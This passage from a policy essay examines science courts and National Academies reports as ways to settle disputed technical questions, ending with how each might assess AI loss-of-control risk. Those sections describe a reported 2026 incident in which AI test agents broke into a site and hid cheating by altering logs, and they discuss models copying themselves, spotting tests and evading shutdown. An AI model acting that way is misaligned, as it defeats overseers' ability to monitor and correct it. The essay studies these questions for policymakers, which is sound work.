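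3. The court appoints judges who are established scientists in neighbouring fields. Nobody who does research on the disputed subject, or who has an obvious bias, can be a judge. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer to advise him, keeps order.
4. Each side writes down the facts it considers relevant, and the other side accepts or contests each one.
5. The advocates present evidence on the contested statements and cross-examine each other in public.
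6. The judges publish a report. It lists the statements that both sides accept, rules on the contested ones where it can, and identifies those on which the evidence is too thin for a ruling. It can also suggest research that would help.

The report would have no legal force. The task force wrote that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" and aimed only to give officials a credible technical basis for urgent decisions.

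Mazur considers the fourth step the most important addition to the earlier proposals. It produces something useful before anyone argues in front of a judge, because a legislator who has heard two scientists contradict each other usually does not know how much they agree on.

About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, attended and ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Jimmy Carter, who had endorsed the principle too, became president that month, but the plan for a national experiment faded away. Mazur says the new White House had other priorities. Kantrowitz believed that politicians did not want an institution they might not be able to control. He may have been partly right,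 since a published ruling would have limited what officials could say about the facts.

### Mazur's version and Drexler's fact forum

Mazur had independently devised almost the same procedure while comparing the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had presented the decoupling theory in Geneva, put him in touch with Kantrowitz. In Mazur's original version, the judges could say how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, but not how many cancers society should accept in return for electricity. They could also find that neither side was wrong, because the data were consistent with both views.

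Mazur later tested the exchange of written statements in New York State, where scientists disagreed about whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings over three years but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked two who warned of a hazard, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, to list their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. Mazur stopped there, before any debate, because he had shown that the two sides could isolate the facts in dispute.

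In this and a few similar trials, Mazur was surprised to find that once the two sides had compared their statements, they disagreed about relatively few. Nobody could settle those disagreements because the necessary data did not exist, so judges would only have reported that the questions were unanswerable. He therefore suggested dropping the judges and keeping the referee, who would help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

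Field is less sure that the court could do without judges. A side that benefits from the existing policy has little reason to concede anything to a mediator, and may do so only if someone has the power to rule its evidence inadequate. This seems right when one side gains from delay, but if both scientists want to find out where they differ, a referee may be enough.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* under the name *fact forum*. Each side would first list the facts it considered most important, in order. A referee would take the top items on each list and, mostly in writing, try to negotiate wording that both sides could accept. Where they still disagreed, a technical panel would write an opinion on what seemed to be known and what remained uncertain. The forum would make no policy recommendations.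 Drexler kept Kantrowitz's judges but used them only where negotiation had failed, which also makes his version cheaper than a full hearing.

### The Minnesota power line

Rudy Perpich of Minnesota was the first governor to try to hold a science court. Two power cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across farmland from North Dakota to a town near Minneapolis. Farmers had persuaded county commissioners to refuse permission, but a new state law moved the decision to a state agency. According to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020), a state council held hearings, rejected claims that the line would harm people's health, and let construction go ahead. The state's supreme court upheld the decision. Protesters then blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and opponents of the line shot and injured a guard.

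Perpich suggested a science court in early 1977, soon after taking office. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the protesters, but the two sides never agreed on the terms, and the attempt had ended by the spring of 1978 without a court ever meeting.

The protesters had shown some interest. MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy* describes the December 1977 issue of their newsletter, which carried articles in favour of both a science court and a halt to construction. Agreement may have been difficult partly because the utilities already had the permission they needed, so a science court could only delay them or damage their case. In every trial Mazur knew of, too, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the side that was winning had to be pushed.

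A ruling on health might not have ended the protests. The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed farmers and concluded that health and safety were not their main reasons for opposing the line. Casper was not neutral, since he ran for lieutenant governor on a campaign about the power line. But the farmers had also lost a decision that their counties had once made in their favour, which a finding about electric fields could not have restored.

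Kantrowitz argued that Minnesota had turned to the procedure too late, after positions had hardened. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, partly agrees, concluding that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once a controversy has reached the public. Kantrowitz himself reported two successes of that narrower kind. He said that the threat alone of a science court had brought experts together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies then changed their advice. He also said that the federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

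Catastrophic AI risk is a poor subject for a science court by Banks's test, because the controversy is already very public, though some of the technical questions within it are much less public.

### The aspartame board

The closest thing to an official science court was a board that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up to judge whether the artificial sweetener aspartame was safe. The FDA had approved aspartame in July 1974. A consumer lawyer objected, and so did John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that three scientists from outside the agency heard the case. The FDA suspended its approval while auditors spent more than two years checking whether the manufacturer, G. D. Searle, had reported its animal studies honestly. They found the studies authentic.

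FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), the agency's final decision, describes how the board worked. Olney, Searle and FDA's own food bureau each nominated candidates, and the acting commissioner chose a brain scientist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980, with scientists rather than lawyers asking the questions.

In October the board ruled that aspartame would not cause brain damage that leads to mental retardation. But it found, by three votes to none, that the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and it withdrew the FDA's approval until Searle had done more tests. The following July a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the finding on brain damage, reversed the one on tumours, and approved aspartame.

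The dispute about tumours depended largely on how often untreated rats of the same strain develop them. The table gives the rates that Hayes discussed.

| Untreated rats | Share with brain tumours |
|---|---|
| Three published studies | 0.09%, 0.6% and 0.7% |
| National Cancer Institute data | 2.2% (8 of 368) |
| Another set of data | 3.2% |
| Searle's own untreated rats | about 2% (7 of 356) |

The board gave most weight to the published studies, which put the rate of brain tumours in ordinary rats below 1%. The 2% rate among Searle's untreated rats therefore looked strange, and the board decided that the main studies could not show that aspartame was safe. Hayes thought 2% was normal. He argued that researchers are more likely to miss a tumour than to report one that isn't there, so the published figures were probably too low. If he was right, Searle's untreated rats were a fair comparison,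 and the rats that ate aspartame did not do clearly worse.

Hayes's argument about missed tumours is good. His use of a new Japanese study is weaker, because the study arrived after the board had ruled and nobody at the hearing had examined it critically. His advisers were also divided. UPI (1987) reported that three statisticians on a team of six thought Searle had not proved aspartame safe with "reasonable certainty", the standard the rules required. GAO later found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes to approve aspartame.

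Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, writes that the board identified the scientific disagreements fairly well but did little to give FDA an authoritative basis for its decision. She blames too strict a separation between fact-finding and policymaking. That does not quite fit the board's instructions, because FDA had also asked it whether aspartame should be allowed. The board might have been more useful if it had reported only the facts. It could have said that the studies cleared aspartame if the normal tumour rate was about 2%, but not if it was below 1%, and listed the reasons for believing each figure. Hayes would then have had to explain his choice of rate, but he could have made it without overruling anyone.

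### Two judgments on missile defence

In 1969 the Senate debated Safeguard, a system meant to protect American missiles in their silos from a Soviet attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who supported it, calculated that without protection a future attack might leave only about 5% of the Minuteman missiles. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed it, estimated that about a quarter would survive. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the two witnesses were giving senators estimates of about 50 and about 250 surviving missiles.

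Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who analyse such problems, to examine the testimony. In a report published in the journal Operations Research in September 1971, its committee mostly sided with him and severely criticised the opponents' calculations. Rathjens and his allies had refused to take part because they did not accept the society's right to judge them.

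The inquiry showed that specialists could retrace a calculation given in testimony and identify the assumptions that produced the gap, such as how strong the silos were and whether the Soviet Union could replace missiles that failed. But the report appeared two years after the Senate had narrowly approved Safeguard. It also did not decide whether Safeguard would work, or whether 50 surviving missiles, together with submarines and bombers, would be enough to deter an attack, so a senator could have accepted every correction and still voted against the system. And because one side did not take part, that side's supporters could dismiss the result as Wohlstetter's profession judging his critics.

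Kantrowitz had a more cooperative pair of opponents at Dartmouth College on 24 May 1985. The subject was President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles partly from space. Edward Gerry, who had served on a team advising Reagan on the plan, faced Richard Garwin, a physicist and one of its leading critics. Mandel (1986), in *Star Wars*, reports that they agreed on fifteen statements. One was that no defence could work if an enemy could place space mines within lethal range of the defence's satellites. They also agreed that Soviet countermeasures were a fundamental problem, and that the programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure critics had raised in public.

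Gerry and Garwin spent the morning agreeing, and Kantrowitz was "absolutely flabbergasted". He said the public session that afternoon was embarrassing because there was almost nothing left to discuss.

Mandel calls the agreed statements "hardly breakthrough propositions". That undersells them a little, since a legislator who had heard only the public campaigns would not have known that an adviser on the programme accepted that countermeasures were a fundamental problem. But the statements did not settle whether engineers would solve that problem, so Gerry could believe they would and Garwin that they would not. A forecast of the system's effectiveness would not have ended the debate either. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a shield that stopped 90% of missiles would let through enough to do unacceptable damage. Robert Jastrow, a Dartmouth professor who supported the programme, thought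 an imperfect shield was worth having because it would make Soviet planners unsure that a first strike would succeed.

### The main objections to a science court

Critics at Leesburg and afterwards doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that this is possible only for questions that need simple measurement and little interpretation, and that such questions rarely cause much controversy. A 1993 federal report cited the same doubt as the main reason the proposal died. Mazur replies that separating facts from values never caused serious trouble in any of the trials. People who disagreed about compensating residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump, could still agree to ask whether the leaking chemicals had made anyone ill.

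Mazur is right that people can word a factual question, but judges' values still affect how much evidence they consider enough. A judge who most fears approving a harmful sweetener will ask for stronger proof of safety than one who most fears banning a harmless one, and both may think they are only reading the data. Judges can reduce this problem by stating how strong the evidence is instead of answering yes or no, so that officials can apply their own standard of proof.

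Casper's main objection was that whoever chooses the question has already made a political choice. The aspartame case supports him. Olney originally complained about brain damage, and the board rejected that complaint. He raised brain tumours only while the FDA was drawing up the list of questions. The agency's food bureau disagreed with his assessment, but the commissioner added a question about tumours anyway. Without it, aspartame would probably have passed. The task force's procedure partly answers Casper's objection by letting each side submit its own statements. But it could not have helped in Minnesota if the farmers' strongest reasons had nothing to do with science.

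Other critics thought that courtroom methods would reward skilled advocates rather than accurate ones. The lawyer Abraham Sofaer considered adversarial procedure badly suited to finding the truth, because its purpose is to treat both parties fairly. The critics had some reason to worry, since Teller had outperformed Pauling on television for reasons unrelated to his evidence. Kantrowitz's answer was to use scientists as judges, who should be harder to win over with a good performance than a television audience. The university trials also felt more like seminars than trials, according to Mazur, and most of the progress came from exchanging written statements, where speaking skill gives no advantage.

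Jasanoff goes further and argues that adversarial methods make experts more stubborn. In one of her examples, a panel reviewed sulfites, which are food preservatives, for the FDA. It published a draft that recommended warning labels, listened to consumer groups and industry at a public meeting, and then decided that labels would not be enough. The FDA banned sulfites on some foods, and nobody seriously opposed the ban. By contrast, when a panel judged the Environmental Protection Agency's case against Alar, a chemical used on crops, it rejected the agency's animal studies. Environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry, and later tests by the manufacturer apparently confirmed the cancer risk.

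These cases suggest that informal talks can work better, but the cases differed in more than procedure. Doctors had already reported deaths from sulfites, while the evidence on Alar was disputed from the start. Gerry and Garwin ended up closer together after adversarial procedures, as did Becker and Marino and their critics, perhaps because no decision depended directly on the outcome. Scientists may be less willing to concede a point when their words could force a company's product off the market.

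Full cross-examination can also take years. Field recalls that a federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts lasted more than ten years and filled over 7,700 pages.

The most heated objection was that a verdict would gain false authority. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan a serious attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Nelkin feared that readers would remember the ruling and forget its qualifications, much as people in 1958 had remembered only that a test-ban control system was "technically feasible". Supporters replied that the court would only advise, and would publish its reasoning so that others could attack it. *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (Garfield, 1989) argues that the court may shut down debate if people defer to it, and is just another advisory panel if they don't.

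So far the panels have had too little authority rather than too much. Hayes reversed the aspartame board's decision within ten months, and the operations researchers' report came too late to affect the vote on Safeguard. But the FDA has its own scientists, who could argue with the board. A legislative committee with few specialists on its staff might find a panel's ruling much harder to question.

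Judges from neighbouring fields are supposed to understand the evidence without having taken sides, but they bring their own field's habits of thought. In the 1957 dispute over fallout and leukaemia, toxicologists would have seemed ideal judges, but their training inclined them to expect a safe threshold, while geneticists were inclined to expect none. A mixed panel would have been fairer than one from either field, though it might also have split.

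### A docket on the loss of control of AI

Suppose a legislature wanted a science court to judge the claim that "advanced AI may escape human control". No panel could rule on it as it stands. "May" makes it true even if the chance is one in a billion. "Advanced" could refer to this year's models or to ones nobody has built, and "escape" could mean anything from an afternoon of unmonitored activity to a permanent takeover.

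The advocates would have to break the claim into smaller ones. The advocate worried about AI might begin with "AI agents already try to escape control". A sceptical advocate would object, as Becker and Marino's opponents did, that this is vague and untestable. "Try" implies an intention, and the statement leaves out which agents are meant and what they did. The worried advocate could then point to the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, and rewrite the claim as the first statement in the table below. The other three statements cover abilities, tests and safeguards.

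| Statement | Evidence the panel would need | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| In the July 2026 test, OpenAI's agents interfered with logs to hide cheating, although nobody had told them to. | The agents' instructions, messages and logs | True or false, if OpenAI supplied the records |
| At least one existing model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there for a week while its developer tries to stop it. | A controlled experiment by independent testers | A result, or a design for the missing experiment |
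| The leading models can tell a safety test from ordinary use at least 90% of the time. | Trials that mix tests with real tasks | A measured rate with a margin of error |
| No developer has shown that a model trained not to deceive its operators stays honest in situations unlike its training. | Published research and companies' internal studies | False if the other side can produce a convincing study; otherwise true for now |

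The sceptic would also add statements, such as that no AI system has yet kept running for long after its developer tried to shut it down. If the worried advocate accepted that statement and the sceptic accepted the one about the logs, the legislature would have two agreed facts before the hearing began. Each would be misleading without the other, like Selove's two conclusions about fallout.

The judges could come from computer security, statistics and the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls. They would also bring habits of thought from their fields. Security specialists assume that someone will exploit any weakness, while statisticians may be slow to draw conclusions from a single incident.

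Even if the panel upheld all four statements, it would not have shown that people will lose control of AI. That claim is mostly about future systems, for which there are no data, and Mazur found that disputes cannot be resolved without data. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 is a forecast, so judges could not declare it true or false. They could check the measurements behind it, record what each advocate expects to happen within a year, and meet again to compare those predictions with what happened.

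The panel also could not say what chance of losing control is acceptable, or whether a legislature should respond with a pause, strict liability or no action. Different judges would have to assess whether China would follow an American pause.

This docket would have the same problem as Minnesota's. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by the autumn of 2026, so opponents of new rules were getting what they wanted and had little reason to take part. OpenAI had declined to send its chief executive to the Senate's September hearing. The panel could not properly judge the statement about the logs without the company's records, and it would struggle to judge the statement about honesty without unpublished research.

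Speed would be another problem. The aspartame board took eight months to rule after its hearing, but its evidence from rats was unlikely to go out of date in that time. A finding about which AI models can copy themselves could be out of date before the judges published it, so the panel would have to date each statement and repeat its tests.

There is no well-known formal proposal for a science court for AI. Such a court could start without a government. By 1993 Mazur thought science courts belonged in universities, where they are cheap and students learn from them. A university could run most of this docket with a referee and two scientists as willing to take part as Gerry and Garwin were, but it could not compel OpenAI to hand over its logs.

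## What can a National Academies report settle?

Kantrowitz wanted scientists to argue in public before judges who had not taken sides. American governments have more often used *consensus reports*. An appointed committee of specialists with varied views weighs the evidence and argues in private until all its members can sign the same text.

The best-known publisher of such reports is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit that works under an 1863 congressional charter. In *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (2006), Blair, then head of the Academies' engineering and physical sciences division, told a House committee that the Academies produced about 200 reports a year and that Congress had ordered about 25 of them.

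### How a committee reaches consensus

Congress can order a study in a law, but a federal agency usually pays for it. Foundations sponsor some studies, and the Academies pay for a few themselves. Blair said the federal agency's contracting often took six to nine months before work could start.

Staff and the sponsor first agree on a *statement of task*, the list of questions the committee must answer. According to the National Academy of Engineering, a governing board must approve it and sometimes turns down a study it considers badly framed. The wording matters because reviewers later check that the committee answered all the questions and did not go beyond them.

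Committee members are unpaid and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The Academies publish the proposed names and invite comments. They normally exclude anyone whose finances the study could affect. If they cannot find the expertise elsewhere, they appoint the person and disclose the conflict. They treat strong opinions as biases that staff should balance by appointing people with opposing views.

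The committee hears outside evidence mostly in public but deliberates in private, and the public gets only a brief summary of each closed meeting. This lets members change their minds without embarrassment, which was hard for Pauling and Teller on live television. But a legislator who reads the report can't tell which findings the committee nearly split over.

Outside experts then review the draft anonymously. The committee must answer each comment but need not accept it, and one or two independent monitors judge whether the answers are good enough. The sponsor cannot ask for changes. The National Academies' guidelines for reviewers require the committee to acknowledge gaps in the evidence and to say when a conclusion rests mainly on value judgements or its collective opinion, which no hearing requires of a witness.

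Every committee member has to approve the final text, but a member who disagrees with part of it can publish a dissent alongside it, though this is rare. The political scientist James Q. Wilson did so in the Academies' 2004 report on firearms and violence. The rest of the committee thought the evidence was too weak to show whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns affect crime, while Wilson thought it showed that the laws reduce murder. The report printed his dissent and the committee's reply, so readers could compare the arguments.

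Blair put the average study at 18 months. A later account, Issues in Science and Technology's *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, implies that a traditional study takes nearly three years. A full study commonly costs about a million dollars, although the members are unpaid. The Academies can work much faster in an emergency. Blair mentions two studies that took about six months and one on climate science that took a month.

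In March 2020 the Academies began publishing *rapid expert consultations*, short papers that answered officials' questions about COVID-19. One committee produced 11 in its first month.

| | Consensus study | Rapid expert consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time | 18 months to nearly three years | Four to eight weeks |
| Authors | A committee chosen for balance | Specialists on a narrow topic |
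| Outside review | Yes | Yes, but faster |
| Content | Findings, conclusions and usually recommendations | Evidence and options |
| Whose position it represents | The Academies' | The authors' |

### The 1956 report on radiation

The Academy began its first large review of radiation hazards in 1955, after the Bravo test alarmed the public. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, so the Academy did not depend on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for money. Warren Weaver, an officer of the foundation, chaired the committee on genetics, whose members included Hermann Muller and Alfred Sturtevant. Shields Warren, formerly of the AEC, chaired the committee on pathology.

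In June 1956 the geneticists reported that any dose to the reproductive organs, however small, could cause harmful mutations. They recommended that people receive on average no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by the age of 30. They estimated that medical X-rays would contribute about 3 roentgens in that time and that fallout, at the recent rate of testing, would contribute about 0.1. A careful reader could have reached both of Walter Selove's later conclusions from this, that fallout added a tiny risk and that it would still do harm.

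The Academy found that fallout was slight compared with other radiation, and also that no dose was harmless. Few people in politics used both findings. When Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests during the 1956 presidential campaign, President Eisenhower's side cited the first finding and opponents of testing preferred the second, though neither side misquoted the Academy.

The review put the Academy's authority behind what most geneticists already believed about inherited mutations. It barely discussed cancer, so it did not settle the dispute over cancer that dominated the 1957 hearings. If Edward Lewis or another geneticist with his interests had sat on Warren's committee, it might have examined the leukaemia data a year earlier, though its members might not have agreed.

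### Two reports on the test ban

The Academy had a better-defined job after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Senators had heard two technical objections, that the United States could not be sure of its aging warheads without testing them and that other countries could cheat. A committee led by the physicist John Holdren examined both and published *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* in 2002.

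Holdren's committee concluded that the United States could keep its existing warheads safe and reliable without nuclear tests if it paid for enough inspection, skilled staff and remanufacturing. It pointed out that even when the country was free to test, nobody had seen a need to regularly explode old warheads from the stockpile. This was a stronger answer than the laboratory directors had given in 1999, because the committee questioned the assumption that engineers found defects by testing.

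On cheating, the committee judged that monitors could identify an explosion of about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It also concluded that a country using Albert Latter's idea of muffling a bomb in a cavity could not count on hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. Holdren's committee thus gave senators numbers that the 1999 debate had lacked, whereas the geneticists of 1956 had mostly confirmed what their field believed.

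Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had helped talk President Carter out of a comprehensive test ban, served on the committee. His signature should have counted for more with doubtful senators than the signature of another physicist from an arms-control group.

The Obama administration asked for an update, which a second committee, chaired by the physicist Ellen Williams, published in March 2012 after a delay for a government security review. The committee found that both the monitoring network and the understanding of old warheads had improved since 2002. It also judged that Russia and China could not deploy new kinds of strategic weapon outside their past testing experience without several tests of more than a kiloton, which monitors would probably detect.

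The United States did not ratify the treaty after either report. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty, so the White House did not want to use the first report to argue for it. Barack Obama supported the treaty but never brought it to a vote. Approval required 67 senators. When the second report appeared, Obama's party and its allies had 53, so at least 14 Republicans would have had to vote yes.

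Both committees had also left open whether the treaty was in the country's interest, which was the question senators would vote on. A senator could accept every number and still think that the United States should keep the option to test, or that tiny undetected Russian tests would matter. The committees were right to leave this to elected officials, but opponents could then fall back on judgements about Russia and deterrence that a committee of physicists could not refute.

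### Rival accounts of climate science in 2025

Nobody in government commissioned a competing report on the test ban, but in 2025 the Academies faced one on the *endangerment finding*, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on those gases.

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The proposal relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers picked by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. All five doubted the mainstream view of the danger. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), the proposal cited the report 22 times. The fund was one of two groups that sued over the report.

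On 7 August the Academies announced their own review, which they paid for from their endowment and timed to reach the EPA before the comment period closed. The committee finished on 17 September. According to the Academies' summary, the committee found that the 2009 determination had been accurate and that the evidence of harm was now "beyond scientific dispute".

The lawsuit challenged how Wright had set up his group, not its science. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise federal agencies to have balanced membership, open meetings and public records. The government argued that Wright's group was exempt because it had only exchanged facts with an official. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Judge William Young rejected that argument on the day the Academies published their report. But he refused to order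 the immediate release of the group's papers, so the plaintiffs could not use them in their comments to the EPA.

Young ordered the records released in December. They indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* (Smith, 2026). On 30 January 2026, Young declared that the Energy Department had broken the law. He dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence against it, and accepted that disclosure had made up for the earlier secrecy. The report stayed on government websites.

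Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. Pillion (2026) reported in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* that the agency left the five researchers' work out of the final rule and argued instead that the Clean Air Act did not let it set limits because of global climate change. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that scientists' opposition and the court's ruling had made the scientific argument too risky to defend.

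That is plausible, but the administration may already have been leaning towards a legal argument. In April 2025 one of the five sent the others an essay that he thought explained well why officials might prefer to act "without a science paper". The Academies' report probably helped to remove a weak scientific argument from the rule, but the policy which that argument had supported still went ahead.

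### Was the Academies' climate committee fair?

House Republicans attacked how the Academies had produced the report. James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee, obtained nearly 1,500 pages of the Academies' records and set out his case in an August 2026 letter.

Some of the evidence in Comer (2026) is poor. Comer writes that the Academies showed their bias at the start, because the press release announcing the review already called the evidence beyond dispute, but in a footnote he dates that release to 17 September, when the committee had finished. He also objects that an internal memo named Congress and the courts as intended audiences, but any report meant to help legislators has Congress as an audience.

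Other documents are more damaging. On 31 July, before the committee existed, the Academy's president, Marcia McNutt, wrote to a donor that the EPA's position came from "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". The memo said the committee would leave out people with strong public positions that could look political, but according to Comer, many members had publicly taken positions that matched the report's eventual findings. The Academies also kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of possible bias, then made her a reviewer. This can be defended, since reviewers don't write the findings and are supposed to hold a range of views, but it was a careless choice for a report that was certain to be attacked.

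The committee's members did not all lean one way. Three had worked for the oil and gas industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’*. The Academies are withholding some records that would help outsiders judge this, including minutes of closed meetings on 20, 25 and 26 August.

Those dates support a complaint from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), an advocacy group. It pointed out that the public had until 11 September to comment on the committee's membership, and that the report could not be finished by late September unless someone began writing it before the membership was final. The committee held closed meetings three weeks before the comment period ended and published its report six days after it ended. An objection to a member could hardly have made much difference by then.

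None of this shows that the findings were wrong, and much of the committee's evidence had already been peer reviewed many times. A one-month study is not suspicious in itself. The Academies wrote *Climate Change Science* that quickly in 2001, but George W. Bush's White House had requested it and supplied the questions. Nobody in government requested the 2025 report. The Academies chose the question, paid for the report with a donor's help and had a president who had privately dismissed the other side, so critics could call the report partisan without finding a mistake in the science.

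### What the Academies have written about AI

The Academies' 2025 report on biology, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, comes closest to catastrophic AI risk. It began with President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which told the Defense Department to commission a study of how AI might increase biological risks. The committee concentrated on *AI-enabled biological tools*, models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and considered three things that someone might misuse them for:

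- *Designing a toxin or other molecule.* Existing tools could already help with this.
- *Making a known virus more dangerous.* Tools could predict some effects of changes to a virus, but the committee thought their ability was limited, largely by a lack of suitable data.
- *Designing an entirely new virus.* No available tool could do it, and there was too little data to train one.

In each case a person would still have to make the thing in a laboratory, which the committee regarded as a serious obstacle. It also found that the same tools could improve disease surveillance and help develop treatments faster, and it wanted the government to support these tools.

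The committee described what the tools could do at the time, what limited them, and what would show that either had changed. It did not estimate the probability of an attack. It recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials should watch for a new ability if someone assembles the kind of dataset that might make it possible, and watch for the products of that ability if it appears. This is more useful to a legislator than a vague warning because an official can check whether the dataset exists.

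Part of the assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, six months after the report came out, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. This was the kind of change that the committee had told officials to look for, though it was not the new human pathogen that people fear. The researchers had used a well-known virus as a template and had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

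The statement of task also shaped what Congress learned. When Dario Amodei warned senators about biological attacks in 2023, he was mainly worried that chatbots could guide people who lack the skills to carry them out. A committee that concentrated on specialist design tools could do its work well and still leave that worry largely unexamined.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* shows how slow the full procedure can be. Congress ordered the study in a law enacted in January 2021, and the committee released its findings almost four years later, in November 2024. ChatGPT came out between those dates. The committee thought AI could raise productivity considerably, but that nobody could yet predict its overall effect on jobs, and it asked for better data to track what was happening. This was a reasonable answer, but legislators might have hoped for more after such a long wait.

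The 2026 consultation on cybersecurity was meant to be quicker. Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) wrote it up as *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, with money from a family fund, and they alone are responsible for the content. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises their view that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because attacks will take less time and skill, and may favour defenders later. Restricting access to the strongest models could gain time, but they expect other models to develop the same abilities, so they put more weight on better software and on incentives for companies to produce it.

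The three authors also wrote that AI's abilities in this area were developing faster than anyone could measure. The consultation contains no formal findings or recommendations, so it was easier to produce but gives a legislator less to rely on. Three people are also too few to represent a divided field.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, published on 24 June 2026, lists the questions it was meant to explore. They cover people who use AI to attack, people who use it to defend, and weaknesses in AI systems themselves. None covers an AI system starting an attack on its own, as happened the next month when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having told them to.

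### Could the Academies study loss of control?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have asked the National Academies to study loss of control over AI, and they do not seem to have begun such a study. Kearney (2026) reviewed their work in September, when worries about AI safety were in the headlines, and mentioned no such project in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*. The closest items in the Academies' list of AI work, *Artificial Intelligence*, are a 2025 article on making machine learning safer in high-stakes settings and an April 2026 event on securing AI systems.

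The Academies might refuse a request with the wrong wording. In the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, they rule out work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and try to avoid projects that would require value judgements. "Will people lose control of AI?" would probably fail the first test, and "Should Congress pause AI development?" the second. A committee could more easily answer these questions:

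- How often do current AI agents evade monitoring or resist shutdown in tests, and how far do those tests predict behaviour in real use?
- Which safeguards have worked against such behaviour, and which failed in the July 2026 break-in?
- What would developers have to record for outsiders to investigate the next incident?
- What results over the next two years should make legislators more worried, or less?

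The last applies the biology committee's if-then approach to control. A committee might also do better here than a science court, whose judges could not rule on forecasts.

An AI committee would have a harder time getting evidence than the test-ban committees did. They could see classified weapons data because the government owned the data and wanted advice. An AI committee would need company records and, like a science court, could not demand them. The Academies put most written material they receive from outsiders in a file that the public can read. Federal law lets them protect trade secrets, but a developer might still prefer not to take part.

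The best-informed candidates for the committee would often have ties to the companies. The watchdog group POGO (2021) found that nine of the 14 members of an Academies committee on drug pricing had ties to the industry, and that the Academies had disclosed only two of them. An AI committee could exclude current employees and shareholders and question them as witnesses instead. It would lose some expertise in its closed sessions, but the test-ban reports suggest that one or two people with inside experience and no current stake, such as Agnew, can supply much of it.

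Consensus would be the bigger difficulty. Blair told Congress that a committee with a full range of views on a very controversial subject might struggle to agree. Staff can then choose people with a narrower range of views, which makes agreement easier but less informative, or the members can agree on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. A committee whose members put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 50% could unanimously call it "serious but highly uncertain". To prevent this, Congress could ask the committee to publish its members' separate estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest, and to seek consensus only on the evidence. The review guidelines don't seem to forbid this, and Wilson's dissent shows that the Academies can print a disagreement without disowning the report.

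Most Academies studies are slow, but much of the delay comes before the committee meets, while an agency arranges the contract. Congress could set aside the money in advance and ask for a first report in six months. Going much faster than that would mean cutting the steps that make people trust the result. When the Academies hurried in 2025, the chair of the House Science Committee complained of a "markedly compressed timeline", according to E&E News' *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*. The Academies do not revise a report once they have published it, so Congress could also order updates, which matter more for AI than for aging warheads.

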